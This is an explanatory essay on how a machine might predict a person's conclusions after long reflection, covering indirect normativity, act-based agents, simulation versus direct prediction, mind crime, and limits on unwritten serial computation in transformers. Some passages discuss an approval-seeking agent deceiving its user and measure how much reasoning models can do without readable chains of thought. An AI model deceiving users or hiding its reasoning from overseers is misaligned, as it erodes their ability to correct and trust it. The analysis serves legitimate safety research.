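# Predicting the outcome of long human reflection: simulation, direct prediction and goal-directed reasoning

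## What does it mean to predict what a person would conclude after long thought?

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, depend on a machine that can predict what a person would conclude if she thought about a question for a long time. She never does the thinking herself, which might take more time than she has or even longer than a human life. A predictor (any system trained or built to forecast what will happen) supplies her conclusion, and people or other machines act on it.

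Suppose a water authority asks a researcher whether it should allow a new chemical in the treatment of drinking water, and gives her two weeks to answer. She would spend the first days reading studies and find that two of them disagree. She would then write to one laboratory for its raw data, rerun an analysis, drop her first opinion and perhaps come back to it. On the fourteenth day she would write "yes" or "no" with a page of reasons. If the authority needed an answer today, it could instead use a machine to predict what she would have written.

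The horizon is the length of time a person would think before answering. Hers is two weeks, but a horizon can be a minute or a thousand years, and much of the difficulty of predicting the answer depends on its length.

The machine has to predict her answer, which may differ from the true one. If she would misread a table on the third day and never notice, a correct prediction must reflect the effects of that mistake. A machine that knew more toxicology than she does could give the authority better advice while predicting her answer less accurately. In practice, her answer and the true one will often match, because she is competent.

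There may also be no single answer to predict. Her conclusion might depend on which study she opens first, or on a colleague's remark over lunch. The best prediction is then a probability, such as an 80% chance that she writes "no". If she never gets the two weeks, nobody finds out whether the machine was right, but the authority can still test it on other questions where she does take the time. It can't run that test for a century of reflection, so confidence in a very long prediction has to rest on something other than a track record at that length.

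### Why anyone wants such predictions

The modest reason to make such predictions is speed. An AI system that works on someone's behalf may make thousands of decisions a day. That person would like each decision to match what they would choose after careful thought, but they cannot spend two weeks on each one.

The ambitious reason comes from ethics. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued that humanity should at some point go through a "long reflection", a possibly very long period in which people work out what is worth aiming for before they take large-scale, irreversible actions. The idea is prominent in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then reflect, then act on the result. The case for waiting rests largely on past moral mistakes. Many people in past centuries kept slaves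 and saw nothing wrong in it, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first without such serious moral blind spots.

MacAskill and Ord want people to actually do this reflecting. Prediction becomes relevant if a powerful AI system arrives first and needs guidance in the meantime. Its builders could direct it to follow the conclusions that a long reflection would reach, and leave it to estimate what those are. Nobody knows what makes a reflection go well, and this is a problem for predicting one as well as for carrying one out. People who start with a bad method or a missing value could deliberate for centuries and end up confidently wrong.

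### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general strategy "indirect normativity". EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Its appeal over writing the values down directly is that no one has to get the list right in advance.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned the strategy into a precise definition. His construction starts with a mathematical description of a particular person and places her in a simulated environment where she can think for as long as she likes. At the end, she enters a utility function, U, at a terminal. A utility function assigns a number to each option according to how good it is. The AI system's goal is whatever U turns out to be.

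No computer could run this calculation, but the definition does not require one to. The system can treat U as an unknown quantity, just as a mathematician can bet on a theorem she has not proved. It picks the available action a with the highest expected value E[U(a)], where the expectation is over its uncertainty about what the person would finally enter. Such a system could be nearly certain that no sane deliberation would recommend poisoning rivers, and act on that, while remaining unsure about most of moral philosophy. A reasonable probability distribution over the outcomes of the long deliberation would therefore be enough, though it is far from obvious how a machine would arrive at one.

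Christiano (2012) claimed that the goal defined in *A formalization of indirect normativity* was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The construction also assumes a precise description of a person, which nobody has.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after idealised reflection. He also considers a utility function that scores the machine's actions directly, but leaves open whether this is a satisfactory substitute. Scoring actions leads to a rather different kind of machine.

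### Act-based agents

Christiano uses the term "act-based agent", which he credits to fellow alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a system that chooses each action by what its user would approve of or do, and that has no long-term goal of its own. His article *Act based agents*, on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the idea with chess. Someone watching a machine choose a move can have a preference about the move itself, such as castling. She can also have preferences about its consequences, such as keeping the bishop or winning the game. In the longer term, she may want people to respect her research team and, beyond that, to have a fulfilling life. Act-based agents work from the more immediate of these preferences. Christiano admits that he cannot say exactly which difference between the immediate and distant preferences matters.

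Christiano likes these agents because they tolerate error. A machine needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If its picture of her wishes is only roughly right, it will still do things like ask her what to do and refrain from manipulating her, which gives her the chance to correct its remaining mistakes. He compares the right behaviour to a point in the middle of a huge crater, because the designers only have to land somewhere inside.

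However, such an agent has only as much foresight as its user, so it acts wisely only if she is wise. Christiano accepts that users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, since users can draw on other AI systems and on people they trust. He also thinks it would be fine if a person took a few days to reach or evaluate a decision that the machine makes in seconds.

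If a machine has to act within seconds and its user's considered view takes days to form, it must either act on her snap judgment or predict the considered one. Similarly, a chess program can play the first move its pattern recognition suggests, or it can search through many continuations before choosing. Both methods choose only the next move, but only the second involves much deliberation. An act-based agent could likewise aim at what its user would want done *now* if she had two weeks to think about it. The goal is short-range, but the predicted reflection can be of any length.

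Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, collects doubts about whether act-based agents are a separate kind of agent and sorts them into two groups. One is that an agent which picks the action with the highest expected approval is still maximising something, and might do so by tricking the person who approves. Rice reports that Christiano's reply is partly that the agent searches over single actions rather than long sequences, so a scheme to deceive the user would be carried out only if each step won approval separately. That helps, but Rice points out that it seems to depend on what counts as a single action, and Christiano sometimes writes as if something as large as "help me stay in control" were one.

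The other doubt concerns the predictor inside the agent. The best way to predict a thoughtful person may be to build something that pursues goals, in which case the designers would have put goals back into the predictor after removing them from the rest of the agent. Judging that worry requires a fairly exact idea of what "pursuing goals" means.

### Consequentialist reasoning

A person who wants to be in Oxford goes to the airport because they expect a plane to get them there. This is consequentialist reasoning, also called goal-directed reasoning. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as selecting a course of action because of its predicted consequences. It requires predicting where each option leads, preferring some outcomes to others, and choosing on that basis.

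The chains can be short or long. A chess program that searches far ahead reasons this way only about the board. A person can extend the chain beyond the board. The move wins the game, the game wins the tournament, the prize money pays for a rental car, and she drives it to the supermarket for milk. She can also work backward from the milk, asking at each step what would bring it about.

Some behavior looks like the product of goal-directed reasoning but isn't. Spiders' webs catch prey because natural selection kept the genes of spiders whose webs had worked before, not because anyone predicted the catch. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may only be repeating moves that won in the past. Arbital calls these cases "pseudoconsequentialist". Changing the surroundings can distinguish them from real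 planning. When people began using birth control, natural selection did not promptly adjust, whereas a planner trying to spread genes would have. The distinction matters here because a predictor that had only absorbed patterns from past cases might pass for a planner until someone gave it an unfamiliar question.

This has little to do with consequentialism, the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. A burglar who watches a house to learn when the owners go out is reasoning about consequences, but he is doing wrong according to nearly any moral theory. Someone who believes promises must be kept whatever the consequences will still look up which train gets her there in time to keep one.

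### Goals about thinking and goals about the world

The researcher with two weeks has two kinds of goals. She wants the authority to make a safe choice about its water. She also wants to use her time well, so when she has to decide whether to rerun the statistics or read another study, she chooses whichever seems more likely to improve her answer. This choice is as goal-directed as a trip to the airport, but it aims to direct her own thinking.

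The same division applies to machines. An internal goal concerns the predictor's own computation, such as running the calculation that most improves the prediction. For example, a weather system with limited computing power might simulate the clouds over one stretch of coast in fine detail because detail there improves accuracy the most. The system is choosing by consequences, but nothing in that choice favours rain over sunshine. An external goal concerns the state of the world outside the predictor. The water authority's machine would have an external goal if it selected its answers to get the chemical approved, whatever the researcher would have written.

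Arbital raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable machine has to choose its thoughts by their expected results, which would make internal goals hard to avoid. External goals would not necessarily follow. But forecasting and choosing work the same way for both kinds of goal, so finding that a predictor reasons toward goals would not by itself show which kind they were. Much of the disagreement about whether predictors "have goals" arises because people mean different kinds of goals.

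### Where the question comes from

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a post called "Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems". Rice quotes the central claim from the discussion, that a predictor able to predict a system containing a goal-directed reasoner, such as a human in a room, must use some goal-directed machinery of its own. In the comments Taylor explained the reasoning, part of which she attributed to Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, and said she was not fully convinced by it. Christiano replied that he thought the argument was mostly right, but he objected to the lessons for alignment research that his colleagues at MIRI drew from it. The two-week horizon comes from Taylor, who found the claim clear for a person thinking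 that long and much less clear for a person thinking for one minute.

The exchange was informal and left three main questions open. The first is whether a machine can predict the researcher's conclusion correctly without going through the steps she would. The second is whether, if it can't, it could predict an hour of her thinking, feed the result back in and repeat until it reaches the fourteenth day, or split her question among many thinkers who each work briefly, as in Christiano's idealised scheme HCH. The third is whether a machine that predicts her well over two weeks has to pursue goals itself, even if only about what to compute next.

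## How does simulating a person's reasoning differ from predicting only its result?

A machine could reach the researcher's answer about the chemical in several ways, which differ in how much of her thinking they reproduce.

The most literal way is to emulate her brain, which nobody can do today. Engineers would scan it, build a computer model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model through a simulated fortnight. Her opinions about the chemical would arise from the simulated cells, as they do from the real ones, rather than being written into the program. The engineers could check the model against recordings of her brain activity and against her behaviour on short tasks. Here the steps certainly cause the answer, because if the simulated researcher misreads a table on the third day, the mistake affects what she does on the fourth. She also needs an environment that responds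 to her. If she writes to the laboratory for its raw data, the simulation has to supply a reply, and even a perfect copy of her brain does not contain the laboratory's files.

A coarser machine could model her thoughts without modelling her neurons. It would track what she believes, doubts and intends, such as 70% confidence in the first study and a plan to contact the laboratory, and apply rules for how each state leads to the next. Her diary or a recording of her thinking aloud could serve as a check on the model, though people often misreport how they reached a view. In this model, too, a different belief on the fifth day would lead to different thoughts and perhaps a different verdict.

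A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, could instead write out the notes, emails and drafts she would produce, ending with her verdict. Someone could compare these with her old notebooks to see whether they looked like her work. It is harder to tell whether the written steps cause the verdict. The model works from all the text so far, so a reanalysis on page 40 can influence the verdict on page 90. But the question alone might already have fixed the verdict, and the notes might only lead up to it. To find out, someone could reverse the result of the reanalysis and let the model continue. If no change to the notes altered the verdict, the notes would not be causing it.

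Finally, a machine could predict the conclusion directly. Suppose the researcher has ruled on twenty chemicals about which the main studies disagreed, and has rejected sixteen of them. A statistician who knew nothing else could predict "no" with 80% confidence. This method uses none of the researcher's reasoning, and we could check it only against her past verdicts. A neural network that took in the question and her life history might predict better and do far more calculation, but none of that calculation would have to correspond to anything she would think.

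Simulated prediction works through the explicit steps of a person's thought and uses the conclusion they reach as its prediction. The brain emulation and the model of her thoughts both do this, but the statistician does not. The model qualifies even though it skips every neuron, because the steps that matter here are the ones she could write down. The transcript counts only if its written steps lead to the verdict. A machine could also mix the methods, working through the reanalysis in detail but guessing the outcome of a routine week of reading.

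### Simulation theory and theory-theory

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about how people predict one another's thoughts. According to theory-theory, people have an unspoken theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, and they apply it to each other. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each put forward in 1986, people use their own minds as a model of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to guess his opponent's next move. He imagines having her beliefs and aims, decides what he would do, and attributes that decision to her. He needs little general knowledge of how people think, because he uses his own mind to reach the decision.

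Supporters of simulation theory disagree about what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Alvin Goldman emphasized resemblance. Susan Hurley objected that a state could resemble someone else's and still be calculated from detailed psychological knowledge, as theory-theory describes. She thought simulation required reusing the same kind of mechanism, as when someone uses their visual system to picture a banana that another person is looking at.

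Hurley's objection matters more for machines than for people. Two people have similar brains, so if one imagines the other's situation and gets the right answer, similar processes may well explain the success. A language model has no human brain to reuse, so even if it reproduced the researcher's notes word for word, the match would not show that it had reached them the way she did.

### Heal's argument

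Heal suspected that the debate about mechanisms might never be settled. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagined someone who carries a spare heart to predict other people's heart rates. To predict a friend's heart rate after three flights of stairs, he gives the spare heart the right inputs and reads off 120 beats per minute. This looks like simulation, but on a common definition of unspoken knowledge he also has a theory of hearts, because the heart's size, layout and muscle strength each contribute to the result as separate statements in a theory would. The same would be true of someone who carried a spare mind, so the difference between simulation and theory would disappear.

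Heal herself argues that the ability to think about other people's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about whatever those thoughts concern. She compares it with thinking about possibilities. If someone would conclude from rain that the match is off, then when they wonder "what if it rains?" they will conclude that the match would be off. It makes no sense to suppose that they have one theory for actual rain and a separate one for possible rain. In Heal's view, it makes just as little sense to suppose that people have a theory of thoughts about rain that is independent of what they know about rain.

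The argument depends on the fact that what a thought represents determines where it leads. General psychological knowledge, such as that people tend to act on their desires, is too vague to show what a particular set of beliefs will lead to. To predict what the researcher will conclude from two conflicting studies, someone has to consider the studies and work out what they imply.

Predicting a person's conclusions by theory instead of simulation would require a theory of how people reason from any set of beliefs, including how they use background knowledge and handle exceptions. AI researchers who tried to write down such rules ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying which of the many things a reasoner knows are relevant in a given situation. Heal points out that if theory-theory were correct, every child would already know the solution to this problem.

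She limits the claim to ordinary people and the usual cases. She leaves open whether a future science could predict thoughts by other means. She is sympathetic to the idea that no science could, but says she has not made the case for it. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine that predicts the researcher in a way no person could.

Heal later called this kind of thinking "co-cognition", which just means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person. In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, first published in 1998, she separated the claim about co-cognition from hypotheses about what happens in the brain. She thinks philosophers can establish the claim about co-cognition without experiments.

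### The reply from Nichols and Stich

Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, replied with an imaginary New Age religion. Pam believes in it, and Jack, an atheist, finds its vocabulary meaningless. He hears that Pam thinks a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", but he can't tell whether she expects it to succeed. Then he learns that she also believes a hostile bekong succeeds against anyone whose "kong" is not "debinating" him, and that kongs do not debinate people in Sam's condition. Jack can now predict that Pam thinks Sam will lose his Clear, although he still doesn't know what any of this means.

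In a second version, Jack does not understand the logical words either. He learns only that when members of a related sect have believed something of the form "p * q" for more than three days, they also come to believe "%q". He can apply this rule to a string of nonsense and correctly predict a new belief. Nichols and Stich conclude that predicting someone's thoughts takes a lot of information about what they think, but does not require the ability to think the same things.

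Nichols and Stich accept a weaker version of Heal's claim, that people usually rely on co-cognition and would be lost without it, and they say nobody ever denied it. For example, if Stich wants to know what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, the obvious method is to do the sum himself.

The counterexample shows that prediction is possible without understanding, but it gives less support to the idea that a predictor can skip the steps. Jack gets his answer by chaining Pam's beliefs together, which is roughly how Pam would reach it herself. He also succeeds only because someone tells him every rule he needs. Nobody could write such a list for two weeks of toxicology, so a machine could not use Jack's method to predict the researcher and would in practice have to know some toxicology.

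But a predictor can use toxicology without repeating the researcher's reasoning. An expert who saw at once that one study had used contaminated samples could predict that she would eventually discover this and write "no", without going through the eight days it would take her. Heal's argument gives us reason to think that a good predictor has to think about the chemical, but not that it must have the researcher's thoughts in the same order. How much reasoning such shortcuts can skip depends on the problem. They are also less useful where she would make a mistake, since expertise about chemicals won't reveal that she tends to misread a certain kind of table.

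### Are language models simulators or predictors?

A similar disagreement arose over language models. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Such a model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern how any situation develops without favouring an outcome. The characters in the text, which janus called "simulacra", can have plans and goals, but the model will continue a story in which the villain wins as readily as one in which he loses.

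If that is right, the way to get a difficult conclusion from a model is to have it continue a text in which someone is working out the problem. janus thought it would be a mistake to ask directly for an article from 2,000 years in the future that solves the problem. Articles present a solution in an order that suits the reader, which is unlikely to be the best order for finding it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth also distinguishes between simulating people at work in a safe refuge and predicting what an actual future will contain.

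The same applies to the researcher's one-page report. If the report opens with "no" and then gives her reasons, a model writing it must produce the verdict before any of the reasoning. If the model writes her notebook first, it can draw on fourteen days of notes when it reaches the verdict. So the same model could make a direct prediction or something much closer to a simulated one, depending on which document someone asks for.

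Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that thinking of GPTs as imitators leads people to underestimate what their training rewards, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who starts with the primes 101 and 103 can multiply them and write "10,403, 101, 103" in a few seconds. A reader who has seen only the first number must factor it to predict the other two. This is tedious with small primes, and no known method is practical on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

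Yudkowsky's more ordinary examples include the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it can mean predicting nature. He added that people spend hours or days on a piece of writing, while a model has only a fixed number of computing steps for each token. Predicting exactly which mistake a person will make requires knowing her very well, even though she makes it without effort. An actress who predicts a person's errors and reproduces them on stage isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person. He called it "naked mathematical truth" that these models' task is harder than being a human, and he thought it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

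Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed that the training task doesn't limit models to human ability, but he rejected much of the rest of the argument. He argued that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, and that this task sets no upper limit on ability either. For example, one of his friends helped analyse the particle collisions that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which meant predicting the output of an enormously complicated machine. If both tasks are unlimited, the difference between people and models must come from the data they receive, how they are built, and the resources they have.

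Limited computing power changes how a good predictor would work. Kulveit divided human errors roughly into systematic and random ones. Simulating the process that produced a systematic error often takes less computation than predicting the error any other way. Random errors are unpredictable, so an efficient model would devote little computation to them. A shortage of computing power might therefore push a model towards thinking like the person it predicts or towards a method no person would use, and the training task does not determine which.

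One commenter on the exchange illustrated the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything difficult. Other commenters complained that Yudkowsky's title describes what the models are, while his argument is about what their training rewards. Being trained to predict does not determine how a model makes its predictions.

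Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of how their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A typist would look at the margin, but Claude, roughly speaking, represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on coils in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the coils. No person would describe their own thinking this way, but Alexander points out that human brains appear to use comparably strange structures to track location, without anyone noticing. A system can therefore reason in quite familiar ways at the level of explicit thoughts even if its lowest-level computations are strange.

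A machine trained to predict the researcher need not share her limits, and good predictions are not evidence that it follows her steps. The dispute leaves open which method a given model uses on a given question. The same commenter suggested testing this by comparing two requests. In one, the model directly predicts how a news story will turn out. In the other, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. The water authority could similarly compare the one-page report with the notebook on questions that the researcher has already answered.

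The original argument also concerned models trained only to predict human text. Developers now add several other kinds of training, so a later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post considered the original question largely academic. A model that has learned to solve problems by trial and error may write out useful reasoning that doesn't reflect how any particular person thinks, but the water authority wants the researcher's reasoning.

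### Could the simulated person matter morally?

Even a perfectly accurate simulation might be unethical to run. If the pattern of activity in the researcher's brain makes her conscious, whatever material it runs on, then an emulation with the same pattern is conscious too. It would spend two weeks worrying about drinking water, and then someone would switch it off. An engineer might run the emulation hundreds of times, with small variations, to estimate how likely the researcher would be to write "no".

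Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm "mind crime" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a very powerful AI system that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology, experiments on them, and destroys them when it has learned what it needs.

In a 2008 essay called "Nonperson Predicates", Yudkowsky worried that a machine searching for the most accurate model of a human being might, without anyone intending it, settle on one detailed enough to be a person. He suggested looking for a test that designers could apply to a model before running it. The test could wrongly flag harmless models as possible people, but it must never clear a model that is a person. It should easily clear a weather model, but nobody has a test that would reliably clear a detailed but harmless model of a human being.

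The philosopher John Searle saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of a mind to have real thoughts or feelings than to expect a simulation of a storm to make anyone wet. There is no agreed theory of consciousness that could settle the question.

The risk is presumably smaller when the machine reproduces less of the person. A statistician who counts sixteen rejections in twenty cases has not created anyone. A transcript is harder to judge, because a model could write "I can't bear to get this wrong" without anything in it feeling distress. Christiano's version of indirect normativity doesn't create anyone as long as the AI system only estimates what the person it describes would decide. But the system might run a detailed model of her if that is the best way to make the estimate.

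Anyone who takes the possibility seriously has a reason to prefer predicting the result without simulating the reasoning. But such a prediction leaves people no chain of reasoning to check.

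## When can a prediction take less work than the thinking it predicts?

A direct prediction of the researcher's verdict would be most useful if it took less work than her two weeks of thought. Computer scientists have studied a similar question about programs, which is whether another method can reach the same result in fewer steps. Sometimes it can save a great many steps. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, while the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the answer, 500,500, with one addition, one multiplication and one division.

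### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that such a shortcut doesn't always exist. Their time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems take a certain amount of time to solve, however clever the program. In the theorem's later, sharper form, for any reasonable time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in f(n) steps but not in g(n) steps if g(n) log g(n) grows more slowly than f(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n² steps but not in about n. For an input of a thousand symbols, that is roughly the difference between a million steps and a thousand.

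The proof constructs a problem whose input is the text of a program. The task is to work out what that program would answer if it ran on its own text for a limited time, and then to give the opposite answer. One way to do this is to run the program and reverse its answer. Suppose a much faster program, Q, could also solve the problem. If Q is given its own text, it finishes within the limit, so the correct answer is the opposite of whatever Q answers, which contradicts the assumption that Q solves the problem. The logarithm in the theorem allows for the extra work of running one program inside another.

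The theorem implies that no universal method can predict the results of long calculations much faster than doing them. But it guarantees only that some problems have no shortcut, and the researcher's judgment about a water chemical may not be one of them. The theorem also concerns the fastest possible method, which people rarely use. If she spends a day on statistics that a computer could finish in a second, a predictor can save nearly the whole day.

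The theorem is also a worst-case result. A faster program must fail on some inputs, but it could still correctly answer 99% of the questions people actually ask. For a single yes-or-no question, either a tiny program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" will be right, but it is hard to know which.

### Two long calculations

Suppose five books stand on a shelf, and each of 1,024 cards gives an instruction for rearranging them, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last book to the front". Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. One person following the cards has to do all 1,024 rearrangements one after another.

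A team can finish much sooner. In the first round, 512 helpers each take two neighbouring cards and replace them with one card that has the same effect. In the second round, 256 helpers do the same with the new cards. After ten rounds one card remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The team performs 1,023 merges, so it saves waiting time but hardly any labour. The cards can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order, so a helper can merge cards 501 and 502 without knowing where the books stand after card 500.

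A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random, and changing one letter of the text produces a very different string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 binary digits. Suppose someone applies it to a word, applies it again to the result, and continues for 1,024 rounds. Nobody can start round 501 early, because its input is the output of round 500. Merging two rounds into one table doesn't help, because the table would need an entry for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists. A predictor that skipped the rounds and guessed would get each digit right only about half the time.

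Whether a shortcut exists can depend on what the predictor knows. Suppose someone squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeats this many times. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes this among the tasks that experts believe can't be sped up by doing steps in parallel. But Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner pointed out in 1996 that anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip almost directly to the result. An expert who already knows that a study used contaminated samples has a similar advantage over a researcher who doesn't.

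Her two weeks include some work that can be done in parallel and some that must be done in order. Ten assistants could read ten studies at the same time, one each. But the analysis she reruns on the ninth day depends on what she found on the eighth, so no assistant could start it earlier.

### Serial depth and written steps

This distinction matters for language models because most of them are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, but it needs the results of the layer below. A longer text adds parallel work but no layers. The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The number of layers limits the serial depth of a single pass, which produces one token.

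Pairing takes ten rounds for 1,024 cards and twenty for a million. However many layers a model has, a long enough stack will need more rounds than the model can carry out in one pass. Li and colleagues note that if a widely held conjecture is true, no other method can handle stacks of every length in a fixed number of rounds.

Writing down intermediate steps removes the limit. Each token the model writes becomes input for its next pass, so if it writes down the order of the books after every card, each pass handles only one card. AI researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Li and colleagues proved that, with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can.

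*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of writing out steps depends on how many the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can perform any recognition task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as keeping track of the books. If it can grow as any polynomial, such as the square or cube of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. These results prove that suitable transformers exist, but not that training would produce them.

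In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what a trained transformer can do after its written steps are erased. They trained small models, mostly with four layers, to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length. When the researchers erased these written results before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

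The same team tested larger open models on competition mathematics. Erasing the chain of thought reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing everything. These results are harder to interpret than those for the small models because nobody knows the best possible score on these problems without written steps. A chain of thought also often states the answer before it ends, so erasing it removes the answer as well as the reasoning.

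*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important tasks need long chains of dependent steps, which more parallel computing power cannot replace. Its examples include hard Sudoku puzzles, colliding particles and sequences of decisions. By its definition, the bookshelf problem counts as parallel because the number of rounds grows so slowly as the problem gets larger, whereas He and colleagues class it as serial because no fixed number of rounds is enough.

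Liu and colleagues add that a problem with no general shortcut may still have one in most of the cases people meet, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A less detailed question can also be much easier to answer. For instance, checking whether a very large number is prime is far easier than factoring it. Similarly, predicting that the researcher will write "no" may be much easier than predicting her page of reasons.

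In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper limit on how many dependent steps fit into one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They counted elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, along the longest path whose intermediate steps people can't read. The limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the text adds only 20 operations. A single thought would take many of these operations, and the model may not use all the depth available to it.

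Other designs allow much more unwritten computation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit on this computation of 21,235 operations for a standard Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and then revises them over as many as 48 rounds. Its limit is 608,016 operations if people can't interpret the intermediate drafts, and 23,571 if they can.

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends text through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited this looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. If the number of loops is fixed, each pass is deeper but its depth is still fixed. When Kahn wrote, OpenAI had promised more details of the design but had not published them.

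### What models can solve without written reasoning

Researchers measure how much a model can do without writing out a chain of thought by giving it tasks of different lengths and making it answer immediately. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it, and the model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, used mathematics problems to estimate this time horizon at about three and a half minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

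*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reports tests from September 2026, puts Astra's no-CoT time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to just over an hour.

The Astra estimate is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Adding them reduced the best fit on the short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Astra would probably fail tasks that take a person several days, but the final figure depends heavily on how many such tasks the testers add.

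The scores on particular tasks are easier to interpret. On chains of lookups, where each result shows where to look next, GPT-5.5 got 63% right and Astra got 100%, even with ten steps. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%. The gains were smaller on Sudoku, from 25% to 31%, and on KenKen, another number puzzle, from 3% to 15%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, an informal study, also found that Astra was much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked steps.

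The testers also included the numbers from 1 to 500 with each question as meaningless filler. This raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The filler contains no intermediate results, so it gives the model more room for parallel work but does not add serial depth. Some of Astra's failures on the questions without filler therefore probably came from too little parallel computation, not too few layers.

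Half an hour of work may consist of many small checks that don't depend on one another, while a short Sudoku can require a long chain of deductions. A half-hour time horizon therefore doesn't show that Astra can reproduce half an hour of the researcher's thinking in one pass. The tests also have correct answers, whereas the water authority wants to know what one particular person would answer. In any case, two weeks of work is about 80 hours, or 120 to 320 times Astra's probable time horizon. To predict the researcher's verdict in one pass, a model would need shortcuts, and Taylor's argument suggests that finding them could itself require goal-directed reasoning.

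### Does the order of thoughts matter?

The most useful shortcut would be available if the researcher reached the same verdict by many routes. Her opinion after an hour may depend on which study she opened first, but after two weeks she will have read both, noticed the contaminated samples and written "no" either way. That would make her answer after two weeks easier to predict than her answer after an hour. For example, if each day of work halved the gap between her opinion and the one the evidence supports, fourteen days would shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and her first impression would hardly matter.

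Pólya's urn, a standard example from probability theory, behaves in the opposite way. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the early draws have the most influence.

Something similar could happen to the researcher if she followed the references in the first study she opened, because authors may cite mostly work that agrees with theirs. By the fourteenth day she would be confident, but a different first study could have made her just as confident of the opposite, so her confidence would not show that reflection converges. A predictor that knew which study she would open first could follow her path from there. If chance decided which one she opened, even a perfect simulation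 could give only the probability of each conclusion.

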